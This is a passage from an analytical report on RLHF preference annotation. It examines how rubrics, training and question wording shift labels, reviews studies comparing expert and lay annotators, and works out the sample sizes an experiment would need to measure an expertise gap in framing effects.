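When two responses contain no clear mistake, bonuses and entry tests do little to stop a loaded phrase from affecting the labels. A developer can still introduce a rubric, a training course or a better-worded question, which may leave annotators less room to respond to a stray phrase. But each of these also pushes every annotator in the same direction, as a frame does.

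### How a rubric could change the expertise gap

People disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine three annotators, one who takes it to mean informative, one emotionally supportive and one actionable. Each could apply their own definition consistently over time, so checking their answers against their earlier ones wouldn't reveal that the definitions differed. A rubric can specify which features count, as NVIDIA's guidelines do when they rank correctness above clarity. If surgeons had been rewarding accuracy and laypeople warmth, a shared definition should bring their labels closer together.

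Whether it also narrows the expertise gap depends on who can apply the criteria. The table returns to the two answers about heart surgery, where a phrase in the guidelines favours the answer with the dangerous advice about warfarin. All the figures are invented:

| Guidelines | Laypeople's framing effect | Surgeons' framing effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Criteria that anyone can apply | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
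| Checklist that explains when to stop warfarin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Instruction to check that medical advice is safe | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

In the second row, clear criteria limit annotators' discretion, which halves the phrase's effect on people who miss the mistake. Both groups become harder to sway, and the gap between them shrinks. In the third row, the checklist gives laypeople the one medical fact they need, so 80 percent of them notice the mistake, the same share as surgeons. In the last row, only surgeons can use the added criterion. With it, 95 percent of them find the mistake, while laypeople do no better than before, so the gap grows slightly.

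A developer can't write a separate checklist for each of 40,000 prompts. Rubrics for large projects therefore tend to use general criteria, such as correctness, that mean little to someone who can't judge them.

Many rubrics also split one judgment into several, which can change the answers. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled hateful and offensive statements. Their labels differed significantly depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or were split across two.

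Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't guarantee that the scores are independent, either. Yang and colleagues cite research on halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on each criterion. If a warm tone raises the ratings on all five criteria by 0.2 points, it also raises their average by 0.2 points, so splitting the judgment doesn't reduce the effect of tone.

A detailed rubric can even discourage experts from using their knowledge. In another of Beck's experiments, people checked labels that they believed an AI system had produced. They were less likely to correct a label when flagging an error also required them to supply the right value. A surgeon who has to document every mistake might similarly let small ones pass. This would shrink surgeons' advantage over laypeople, who find fewer mistakes in the first place.

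The rubric's wording is a frame that every annotator on the project shares. "Contains no unsafe advice" and "gives complete advice" could both describe a good medical answer, but the first draws attention to what a response gets wrong and the second to what it leaves out. This difference in emphasis affects the labels only when it helps one response more than the other.

### Explicit criteria in grading

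The best reason to hope that rubrics reduce bias comes from schools. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) gave 1,549 American teachers a short piece of writing about a weekend, supposedly by a second-grade boy. A random half of the teachers read a version that called the boy's brother Connor, which suggested a white author, and the rest read an otherwise identical version that called him Dashawn, which suggested a Black author.

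In the study Quinn reports in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no definition of the levels. They then rated it again with a four-point rubric that covered only how well the writer recounted an event. On the grade-level scale, about 35 percent of teachers rated the white author at grade level or above, compared with 30 percent for the Black author. With the rubric, about 37 percent gave each author one of the top two ratings.

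This is encouraging, but the experiment was barely large enough to establish the change. With roughly 775 teachers for each version, the margin of error on the difference between the authors is about 5 points, so the rubric result is compatible with both no bias and a bias almost as large as the original. Teachers also always used the rubric second, when they had already thought about the piece, and the two scales had different numbers of points.

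The rubric may also have worked by narrowing what teachers had to judge. Teachers who rated the grade level could consider spelling, grammar or creativity, and a stereotype could influence their judgment of any of these. A developer could similarly narrow "helpful" to "answers the question" and might well get more consistent labels, but the reward model would then learn nothing about the other things that make an answer helpful.

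Quinn found no link between the size of the bias and teachers' scores on tests of racial attitudes. If that is right, a developer might do better to change the criteria than to look for unbiased annotators. But the attitude tests may have been poor measures, and only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the main one.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about the expertise gap. First, all the participants were teachers, so it can't show whether a rubric helps professionals more or less than other people. Second, the irrelevant cue was in the student's work. A rubric can direct attention away from a name in an essay or bold text in a response, but it can't prevent its own wording from influencing annotators.

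### Scoring with a rubric and comparing directly

The 51 lawyers who spent about two minutes on each comparison also scored answers with rubrics. Yang and colleagues built JudgmentBench to find out whether comparisons or rubrics are better at identifying good legal work. They took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for a first client interview, from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Each task came with its own rubric, written by legal experts, that awarded points for what an answer should contain and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

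An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level in the prompt, which specified how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced the answer should be. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched method for the next task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

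| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time for each judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the three levels come out in the intended order and −1 when they come out reversed. Comparisons did far better on this measure than rubric scores, although individual comparisons were right only about two-thirds of the time. They could do so because the correlation pools the judgments of many lawyers, with about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. If each comparison had an independent 67 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93 percent of the time. The lawyers' actual pooled comparisons put the higher level first in 91 percent of cases.

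Pooling strengthens whatever the lawyers' judgments have in common, including any preference for length. To reverse which answer was longer, Yang and colleagues made a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these comparisons.

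The researchers then assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter later hurt it. If L is the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else, in percentage points, the shares who chose the excellent answer before and after the reversal are:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length was associated with about 66 percent of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 44 to 94 percent. It doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten answers may have improved in other ways.

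Even so, the result changes how the high correlation should be interpreted. If 17 lawyers each had a 43.7 percent chance of choosing the excellent answer, the majority would choose it only about 30 percent of the time, so pooled comparisons would tend to reverse the intended order. A developer who saw only the original experiment could easily conclude that comparisons reflect expert judgment, when they may largely reflect a shared preference for thorough-looking work.

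Rubrics may have done badly partly because the lawyers who used them paid less attention to length. With the effect of length removed, lawyers comparing answers would choose the excellent one 57 percent of the time by the model's estimate, which is close to the 54 percent for rubric scores. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers repeated the comparisons with the lengths reversed but did not repeat the rubric scoring, and the 57 percent comes from a selected set of pairs.

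A more certain problem is that the criteria seldom separated the answers. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, it got more points in 14.1 percent of cases and fewer in 10.5 percent. Removing the deductions for faults made little difference. The rubrics weren't obviously irrelevant, because 80 percent of the items in a sample of five matched one of the qualities the researchers varied, mostly completeness.

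A rubric can't settle a choice between responses that satisfy it equally well. If annotators must choose anyway, they have to rely on an overall impression, which a loaded phrase can affect. A rubric should therefore reduce framing effects most on pairs where its criteria clearly favour one response, but those are also the pairs where framing was least likely to change the label.

The rubrics may have made lawyers with different amounts of experience judge more alike. With rubrics, lawyers with up to seven years of practice favoured the intended answer about 57 percent of the time and those with at least 20 years about 51 percent. When they compared answers directly, the figures were 74 and 56 percent. But both groups moved toward the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so the convergence, if real, does not look like an improvement. Lawyers using the rubrics also still disagreed, with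 only moderate agreement (0.442) where more than one scored the same answer.

JudgmentBench didn't test framing or expertise, because every annotator was a lawyer and the wording of the instructions didn't vary. It also tested rubric scoring against comparison, whereas NVIDIA's annotators used a rubric to make their comparisons. The results are a good reason not to assume that a rubric improves expert labels, but they don't show whether adding one to a comparison would make those labels less sensitive to wording.

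### Training people and changing the question

A cleaner test of instructions needs people who agree about what is valuable, so that any change in their labels must come from something else. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simple delivery game in which players drive a vehicle across a grid. Each move usually loses a point, each coin earns a point, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. All participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths through the grid.

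People can agree on all the point values and still prefer different paths. Suppose a perfect player could finish with 45 points from the starting position. On path A, the player collects two coins while driving away from the destination, scores −1, and ends where a perfect player could still add 44, for a total of 43. On path B, the player drives straight toward the destination, scores −3, and ends where a perfect player could add 48, for a total of 45.

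Someone who judges only by partial return, the points earned along the way, should prefer A, because −1 is better than −3. Someone who judges by regret, the points given up through poor decisions, should prefer B, because A gave up 2 of the 45 available points and B gave up none. A learning algorithm designed for one standard will misinterpret labels based on the other.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward a chosen standard:

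- They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling participants to use it. The groups had 39 and 43 people, with 42 in a control group.
- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback and worded the question to match. Each group had 10 people.
- They changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). Each group had 9 people.

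They also repeated the training experiment with a twist, in which participants learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged paths in an unfamiliar game set in space. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the standard that the researchers were encouraging:

| Change | Standard | Agreement in control group | Agreement after the change | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
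| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | 1.17 |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | 0.98 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 0.33 |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | 1.43 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.02 |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | 0.44 |
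| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | −0.06 |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect on both standards, and so did training people to use partial return. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points. Asking about better decision-making had no detectable effect, possibly because most people in the control group were already judging the decisions.

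The evidence for the effect of the question is weak. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for that experiment, mostly for failing comprehension and attention checks, and each of the remaining 27 judged about 50 pairs. The statistical tests treated those judgments as independent, so one or two people with unusual habits could have shifted a group's average more than the tests allow for.

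Another experiment suggests that even careful designers can't reliably predict how a question's wording will affect people's choices. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They then asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would focus on how each path had turned out. Agreement with that standard barely changed, but the choices became significantly more consistent with regret, which doesn't count luck. Someone who never tests their rubric may make the same kind of mistake without finding out.

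In the original game, reward functions trained on labels from either reworded question also led to near-perfect play more often than those trained on the control group's labels, provided that the algorithm assumed the matching standard. Training people to use partial return improved their labels but made the learned rewards worse, apparently because the set of pairs lacked some comparisons that the algorithm needed.

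None of the participants were experts, so the experiments don't measure an expertise gap, but the difference between the two kinds of training may bear on it. Partial return requires only addition, and people carried it over to the new game. To calculate regret, they had to know the best available route, and people trained in it reported more difficulty concentrating. A criterion such as "medically sound" is more like regret, because annotators have to know what a better answer would have been. Training might therefore bring laypeople close to surgeons in counting missing sections or checking citations, but leave most of the gap in judging treatment. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that agreement with regret was already high and had less room to rise.

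These particular questions are unlikely to be useful for chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that developers usually treat a response as a single decision, and in that case the standards the study compared largely coincide. The finding that a few words can change people's labels, even when everyone knows exactly how many points each outcome is worth, may still carry over.

### When a change in labels is an error

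The participants who chose different paths after reading about "immediate outcomes" had been given a different question and answered it, so their choices weren't mistakes. An expert annotator whose labels change with the guidelines could be doing the same, so a developer needs some way to tell compliance from error.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have. In the extension role, they apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, they help the developer find out something independent of both the developer and the annotators, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. In the authority role, they are a representative group of the public with some right to decide how the system should behave, even if the developer disagrees.

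Coyne notes that the wording of an instruction can suggest one role or another. The questions in this table are Coyne's examples. The last column applies the roles to framing effects, which is a further step:

| Role | Example question | When a change caused by wording is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | The developer's standards haven't changed |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | The question still concerns the same fact |
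| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The question still concerns the same community's views |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The phrase influenced the decision without giving a reason for it |

Suppose a developer adds the sentence "Prefer concise answers" to the guidelines, and a group of lawyers starts choosing shorter responses. If their role is extension and the developer wants concise answers, they have complied. If the developer added the sentence carelessly and still wants thorough answers, the labels are wrong, but the guidelines are at fault. If the lawyers' task is to say whether a response states the law correctly, the sentence should make no difference, and any change it causes in their labels is an error.

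Authority is the hardest case because there may be no correct answer to check the labels against. Suppose a representative panel is deciding whether a chatbot should discuss a disputed election. If a majority would permit it when asked whether to "forbid" it, but not when asked whether to "allow" it, neither result is false. But by choosing the verb, the developer has decided a question that the panel was supposed to decide.

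What counts as expertise also depends on the annotator's role. When annotators provide evidence about facts, the surgeon is the obvious choice. When they act as an extension of the developer, the best annotator is someone who knows what the developer wants, and practice at annotation may matter more than a medical degree. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project, where the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. A surgeon who ignored their instructions on tone on principle would have shown a small framing effect but been a poor choice for the job.

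Under the authority model, annotators decide on behalf of the public, so a developer has little reason to prefer experts. If surgeons turned out to be harder to sway, filling the panel with them would make the labels more consistent, but the panel would no longer represent the public.

Annotators often can't tell which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that an annotator could reasonably read this as referring to company policy, community standards or their own judgment. The labels then mix answers to different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation.

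Fragmentation could produce an expertise gap that has nothing to do with resisting frames. Suppose surgeons assume that the developer wants their medical opinion, while laypeople try to work out what the developer would prefer. A line such as "our users value a reassuring tone" would then affect the laypeople more. A study would find a positive gap, and the developer might pay for surgeons because of it. Adding a sentence to the guidelines about whose standards to apply might have removed the gap at no extra cost.

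Coyne recommends separating the qualities that developers want to measure and giving annotators the role that suits each one. Style mostly calls for extension, since a developer is entitled to choose how its chatbot talks, while factual accuracy calls for evidence. This is sensible, but when NVIDIA's annotators record that one response is "better" overall, the number reflects both accuracy and style. A change in that number can therefore be partly compliance and partly error.

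To test whether a style instruction changes only experts' preferences or also their judgments of accuracy, a developer could randomly assign them guidelines with or without "Prefer concise answers" and collect an accuracy rating alongside each overall preference. In some pairs, the shorter response should contain a mistake. If the instruction changes experts' preferences but not their accuracy ratings, they have probably treated it as a matter of style. If experts who saw the instruction rate a short answer with a wrong dose as more accurate than the other experts do, it has also affected their judgment of accuracy, which it shouldn't.

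## Direct comparisons of expert and non-expert annotators

Experts and non-experts often disagree when they judge the same AI responses, but that alone doesn't show that experts are harder to sway. Experts may prefer different responses, be right more often, or be less affected by changes of wording, and any of these can be true without the others. Most of the recent comparisons measure preferences or accuracy. The few that come close to measuring framing effects changed a label on the text, not the judges' instructions.

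### The same experts on familiar and less familiar questions

Hwang and colleagues compared the same annotators' judgments on different kinds of questions. Five annotators first ranked AI-written research reports on randomly assigned questions, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three. Four of them then rated reports on separate criteria for questions they had picked from a list as within or close to their field. All five also rated reports this way for questions they had written themselves, usually about their own research. Because the annotators were mostly the same throughout, differences in education or pay can't explain much of the result.

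On the randomly assigned questions, two annotators gave the same verdict (a win for either report or a tie) on 55.0 percent of 600 pairs. Many of the disagreements were mild, with only one annotator calling a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9 percent when these pairs get half credit, but half credit couldn't raise it above 77.5 percent. They probably gave full credit, which would mean that the annotators chose opposite winners in about 17 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher, at 73.1 percent, for pairs that set a top-ranked system against the lowest-ranked one.

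To see whether familiarity with the question mattered, Hwang and colleagues measured how often the annotators agreed with an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Judgment | Questions in or near their field (60 pairs) | Their own questions (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
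| Whether claims have enough support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist, which is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. Even if every pair were independent, the margin of error on a difference between the columns would be about 17 points, and the largest difference is 11. The questions also differed, and Hwang's team had to replace one of the systems that wrote the reports. The figures measure agreement with the AI judge, so they can't be used to determine who was right.

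A follow-up came closer to measuring how easily the annotators were swayed. They reviewed 151 disagreements with the AI judge about whether a passage was relevant, with the judge's reasoning shown where it was available. They could keep their verdict, adopt the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own verdict about equally often whether or not the question was their own (15 to 17 percent), but adopted the judge's more often when it wasn't (p = 0.004). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated the 151 decisions as independent although they came from at most five people. Also, it is often sensible to change your mind after reading an argument about an unfamiliar subject, and a reworded instruction contains no such argument.

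### Writers and general readers

The largest comparison of preferences concerns fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words that imitated a well-known author. In each pair, one of the 28 MFA writers had written one excerpt and an AI model had written the other, and the judges didn't know which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another the one closer to the author's style.

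Some of the AI excerpts came from models that had only instructions and sample passages. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on an author's complete works. The published odds ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. This table converts them to the share of choices that went to the AI:

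| AI excerpt | Question | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples only | Better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions and samples only | Closer in style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Closer in style? | 74% | 80% |

A reward model trained on the writers' judgments in the first row would learn to score the human prose higher, while one trained on the general readers' judgments would learn to score the AI's higher. Fine-tuning brought the groups closer, but the general readers still favoured the AI excerpts by a significantly wider margin than the writers did.

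These results don't measure susceptibility to framing, because the prose itself changed between the first row and the third. Before fine-tuning, it was full of clichés, and the writers were much more likely than the general readers to reject excerpts that AI-detection software flagged. Between those two rows, the log-odds of choosing the AI excerpt rose by about 1.3 among the writers and 0.5 among the general readers. Putting those figures into the formula for the expertise gap gives −0.8, which would misleadingly suggest that the writers were much easier to sway. A developer would hope that writers respond strongly to a real difference in the writing.

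The writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On writing quality, the writers' agreement was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, while the general readers' was 0.08 and 0.12, where 0 is chance. Training could explain the difference, but so could pay, since the writers earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality and the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Even if training explains all of it, high agreement doesn't show resistance to framing.

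The reasons the two groups gave for their choices suggest that they were judging different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed explanations from 28 writers and 131 lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, which appears to be part of the same project. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and how a character's inner life came across.

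Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 readers across five collections of stories. For each reader, they trained a model that used 17 measurable features to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. One group, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion. However, no collection was read by both lay readers and critics, so part of the division may come from the stories. Critics' preferences might have been closer to those of business students if they had judged short film synopses.

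If experts and non-experts do weigh criteria differently, the same instruction can affect them differently even if neither group is more suggestible. For example, a novelist might have to change standards to follow the instruction "Prefer clear writing", while general readers who already reward clarity would change little. The novelist's labels would then shift more, and the formula would give a negative gap.

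### Finding mistakes

In medicine, experts should have a clearer advantage because some answers are wrong, but surprisingly few studies have tested them directly against laypeople. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same AI answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Because the groups rated different qualities, their ratings can't show which group judged better.

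In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of a drug information centre's staff on 70 questions the centre had received from hospital staff. All three preferred the centre's answers and found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. One year of practice was apparently enough to see the difference. But with only one physician at each level, the study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of personality, and all three physicians also co-wrote the paper. The study used ChatGPT 3.5 from 2023, whose mistakes were probably easier to find than those of current models.

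In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested larger groups on a related task. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with written diagnostic advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. For each participant, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. The radiologists were better at noticing wrong advice, which they rated 1.00 point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.40 points lower. Both groups still followed wrong advice too often. About 28 percent of radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong.

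On softer qualities, experts' advantage is harder to establish because the only standard is usually other experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a larger group of crowdworkers rated 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a person offered support. Median agreement among the experts was 0.58 across 21 questions. They agreed well about whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) and poorly about whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). The crowdworkers' ratings weren't reliably closer to the experts' on the questions where the experts agreed most.

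Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which crowdworkers on small tasks tended not to read complex guidelines. This could reverse the expertise gap. If specialists read all the instructions and crowdworkers skip most of them, a loaded sentence will affect the specialists more, simply because fewer crowdworkers will have read it.

### Labels that name the author

Labeling a text with its author can change how people judge it, somewhat like a frame. In Haverals and Martin's *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people read two versions of the same anecdote and chose the one that better matched a given literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's version 47.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 percent of the time when they were swapped, a difference of 13.7 points,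 or 0.56 in log-odds.

Part of that shift may reflect Queneau's reputation, because the label on the human version named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and got the same pattern, but only with AI models as judges. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 participants each read one story of about 200 words with a plain label. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although participants thought the stories labelled as human had taken much longer to write. Seeing both labels side by side may also have made authorship more prominent in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

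Labelling medical advice as AI-written seems to lower its ratings slightly. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice with an AI label about 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable than the same advice with a human label. Neither this experiment nor the two on fiction compared experts with non-experts.

Gaube and colleagues did compare levels of expertise. People had written all the advice on the X-rays, but the researchers told a random half of the physicians that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. The table gives each effect in rating points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other two:

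| Effect on the rating of the advice | Radiologists | Other physicians | Radiologists minus others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instead of wrong | 1.00 (0.12) | 0.40 (0.12) | 0.60 (0.17) |
| "Radiologist" label instead of "AI" | 0.53 (0.15) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.22) |

The radiologists were clearly better at telling good advice from bad, but there is no sign that the label affected them less. If anything, it affected them more. Its effect was statistically significant only among radiologists, though the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.16). This is the best available example of why accuracy can't be used as a measure of resistance to framing. The label didn't significantly affect either group's diagnoses, so it changed what the radiologists said about the advice more than how they used it.

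The label effect on ratings didn't appear again in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which analysed ratings from 222 physicians who had received only correct advice. The "AI" label raised radiologists' ratings by 0.02 points and lowered other physicians' by 0.04, neither significantly. But it raised radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses by 0.32 points, compared with 0.06 among the others. The two experiments don't support the idea that specialists ignore labels, but they don't show a consistent label effect on specialists either.

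An author label is also an imperfect substitute for a loaded instruction. A radiologist who thinks AI systems make more mistakes has a reason to trust their advice less. Todasco and Cesare found that people who liked AI were more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written. Many of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers saw AI as a threat to their livelihoods, so a label might affect writers more than general readers for that reason, regardless of their training. Reward-model annotators usually know that both responses come from AI, which removes this influence.

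Beliefs about authorship can appear to have an even larger effect when they aren't randomly assigned. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, showed 43 mental health clinicians unlabelled answers to letters from a newspaper advice column. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45 percent of the time, yet 94 percent preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. They may have been biased toward experts, or they may have liked an answer first and then assumed an expert wrote it. The study also had no lay group.

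How confident an answer sounds is more relevant to annotation, because AI responses can sound confident when they are wrong. Findeis and colleagues cite work by Tom Hosking and colleagues in which an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors annotators thought they saw. A specialist who recognises the error should be less affected, but one who doesn't may trust the tone as much as anyone else. None of these studies tested this by varying how confident the answers sounded for annotators with different levels of expertise.

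### An experiment that would measure the gap

None of these studies both compared experts with non-experts and varied the wording of an annotation task. *JudgmentBench* included lawyers but no laypeople, and the 15-person survey of reworded requests had no expert group. An experiment could do both by randomly assigning each expert and non-expert to one of two wordings of the same task.

A developer could test whether doctors are less affected by question wording than other people by asking half of each group "Which response is more helpful?" and the other half "Which response is less helpful?". Picking a response as less helpful counts as choosing the other one, so both questions ask for the same judgment. The developer must also predict which response people will choose more often under each wording, because shifts in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. One way is to pair a response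 that has several strengths and several weaknesses with a plainer one. If people look for strengths when asked what is more helpful and for faults when asked what is less helpful, they should choose the mixed response more often under the first wording.

The non-experts should have degrees in other subjects, since a difference between doctors and the general public might come from education alone. Both groups should get the same pay, which the writers and general readers did not. Some pairs should contain a medical mistake and others none, so that the developer can tell whether doctors resist the wording or only find errors. A short question at the end about the instructions would show whether both groups had read them.

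The analysis could use a mixed-effects logistic regression, the kind of model that Hou and colleagues used to allow for differences among AI systems and types of question:

log-odds of choosing the mixed response = b₀ + b₁W + b₂E + b₃WE + person + pair

W is 1 for the "more helpful" wording and 0 for the other, and E is 1 for doctors and 0 for non-experts. The last two terms allow for people who generally like mixed responses and pairs in which the mixed response is better. The framing effect is b₁ in non-experts and b₁ + b₃ in doctors, so the expertise gap is −b₃. A fuller model would also let the framing effect vary between people and between pairs.

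### How many labels it would take

Each combination of a group and a wording is a cell, so the basic experiment has four. When choices in a cell are close to an even split, the log-odds estimated from n independent labels have a variance of about 4/n. The gap adds and subtracts four such estimates, which gives it a variance of 16/n and a standard error of 4/√n. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size g at the usual 5 percent threshold, g must be about 2.8 standard errors:

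g = 2.8 × 4 / √n, so n ≈ 125 / g²

| Gap in log-odds | Independent labels per cell | Total for four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 0.1 | 12,500 | 50,000 |

A gap of 0.2 is small but could matter. For example, a phrase might move an even split to 62 percent among non-experts but 57 percent among experts. At the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers, the expert half of an experiment large enough to detect this gap reliably would cost about $47,000. Their study had 10,920 judgments, almost as many as the total in the table, but only 1,440 came from the writers. If the judgments were divided between two wordings, a study of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.32 or more, even if every judgment were independent.

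If 80 percent of annotators in every cell prefer the same response, the experiment needs about 1.6 times as many labels as it would with an even split, and at 90 percent it needs about 2.8 times as many. Detecting a framing effect among experts therefore takes more labels when the pairs contain an obvious mistake.

To learn whether a deadline changes the gap, the developer would run all four cells with and without the deadline, keeping pay and the rubric the same. Detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 6,300 independent labels in each of the eight cells, or about 50,000 in total, because the change is a difference between two gaps and the uncertainty in both adds up. Testing a bonus or a rubric would take another experiment of similar size, though a shared control condition would save some labels. A developer with a limited budget would do better to measure the gap once under its normal working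 conditions.

All of these figures assume independent labels, and labels from one person are not independent. Someone who likes thorough answers will tend to choose them again and again, so a fiftieth label from that person reveals less about doctors in general than a first label from another doctor. If each person gives m labels and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of:

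1 + (m − 1)ρ

The table applies this to a gap of 0.2, with an assumed correlation of 0.05:

| Labels per person | Factor | Labels per cell | People per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 4,500 | 450 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 10,800 | 220 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 34,200 | 170 |

The experiment needs at least about 156 people per cell, however many labels each person gives. Going from 50 to 200 labels per person more than triples the total number of labels and reduces the number of people needed by only about 50 per cell. Dividing Chakrabarty and colleagues' 28 writers between two wordings would put 14 in each group, and each group's labels would be worth at most 280 independent ones, however many the writers gave.

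A correlation of 0.05 may even be too low. In Gaube and colleagues' 2023 data, differences between physicians accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in whether a diagnosis was correct, on the log-odds scale and after allowing for case difficulty. The correlation between the answers themselves would be somewhat lower. Preferences between AI responses may vary more or less than diagnostic skill, so a developer should estimate the correlation from a pilot before deciding how many experts to hire.

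Giving each person both wordings would require fewer people, because a stable preference for thorough answers would affect both sets of labels and cancel out. But annotators who saw both wordings might notice the change and try to be consistent. Separating the wordings by several weeks and using different pairs would reduce that risk, though some annotators would drop out in between.
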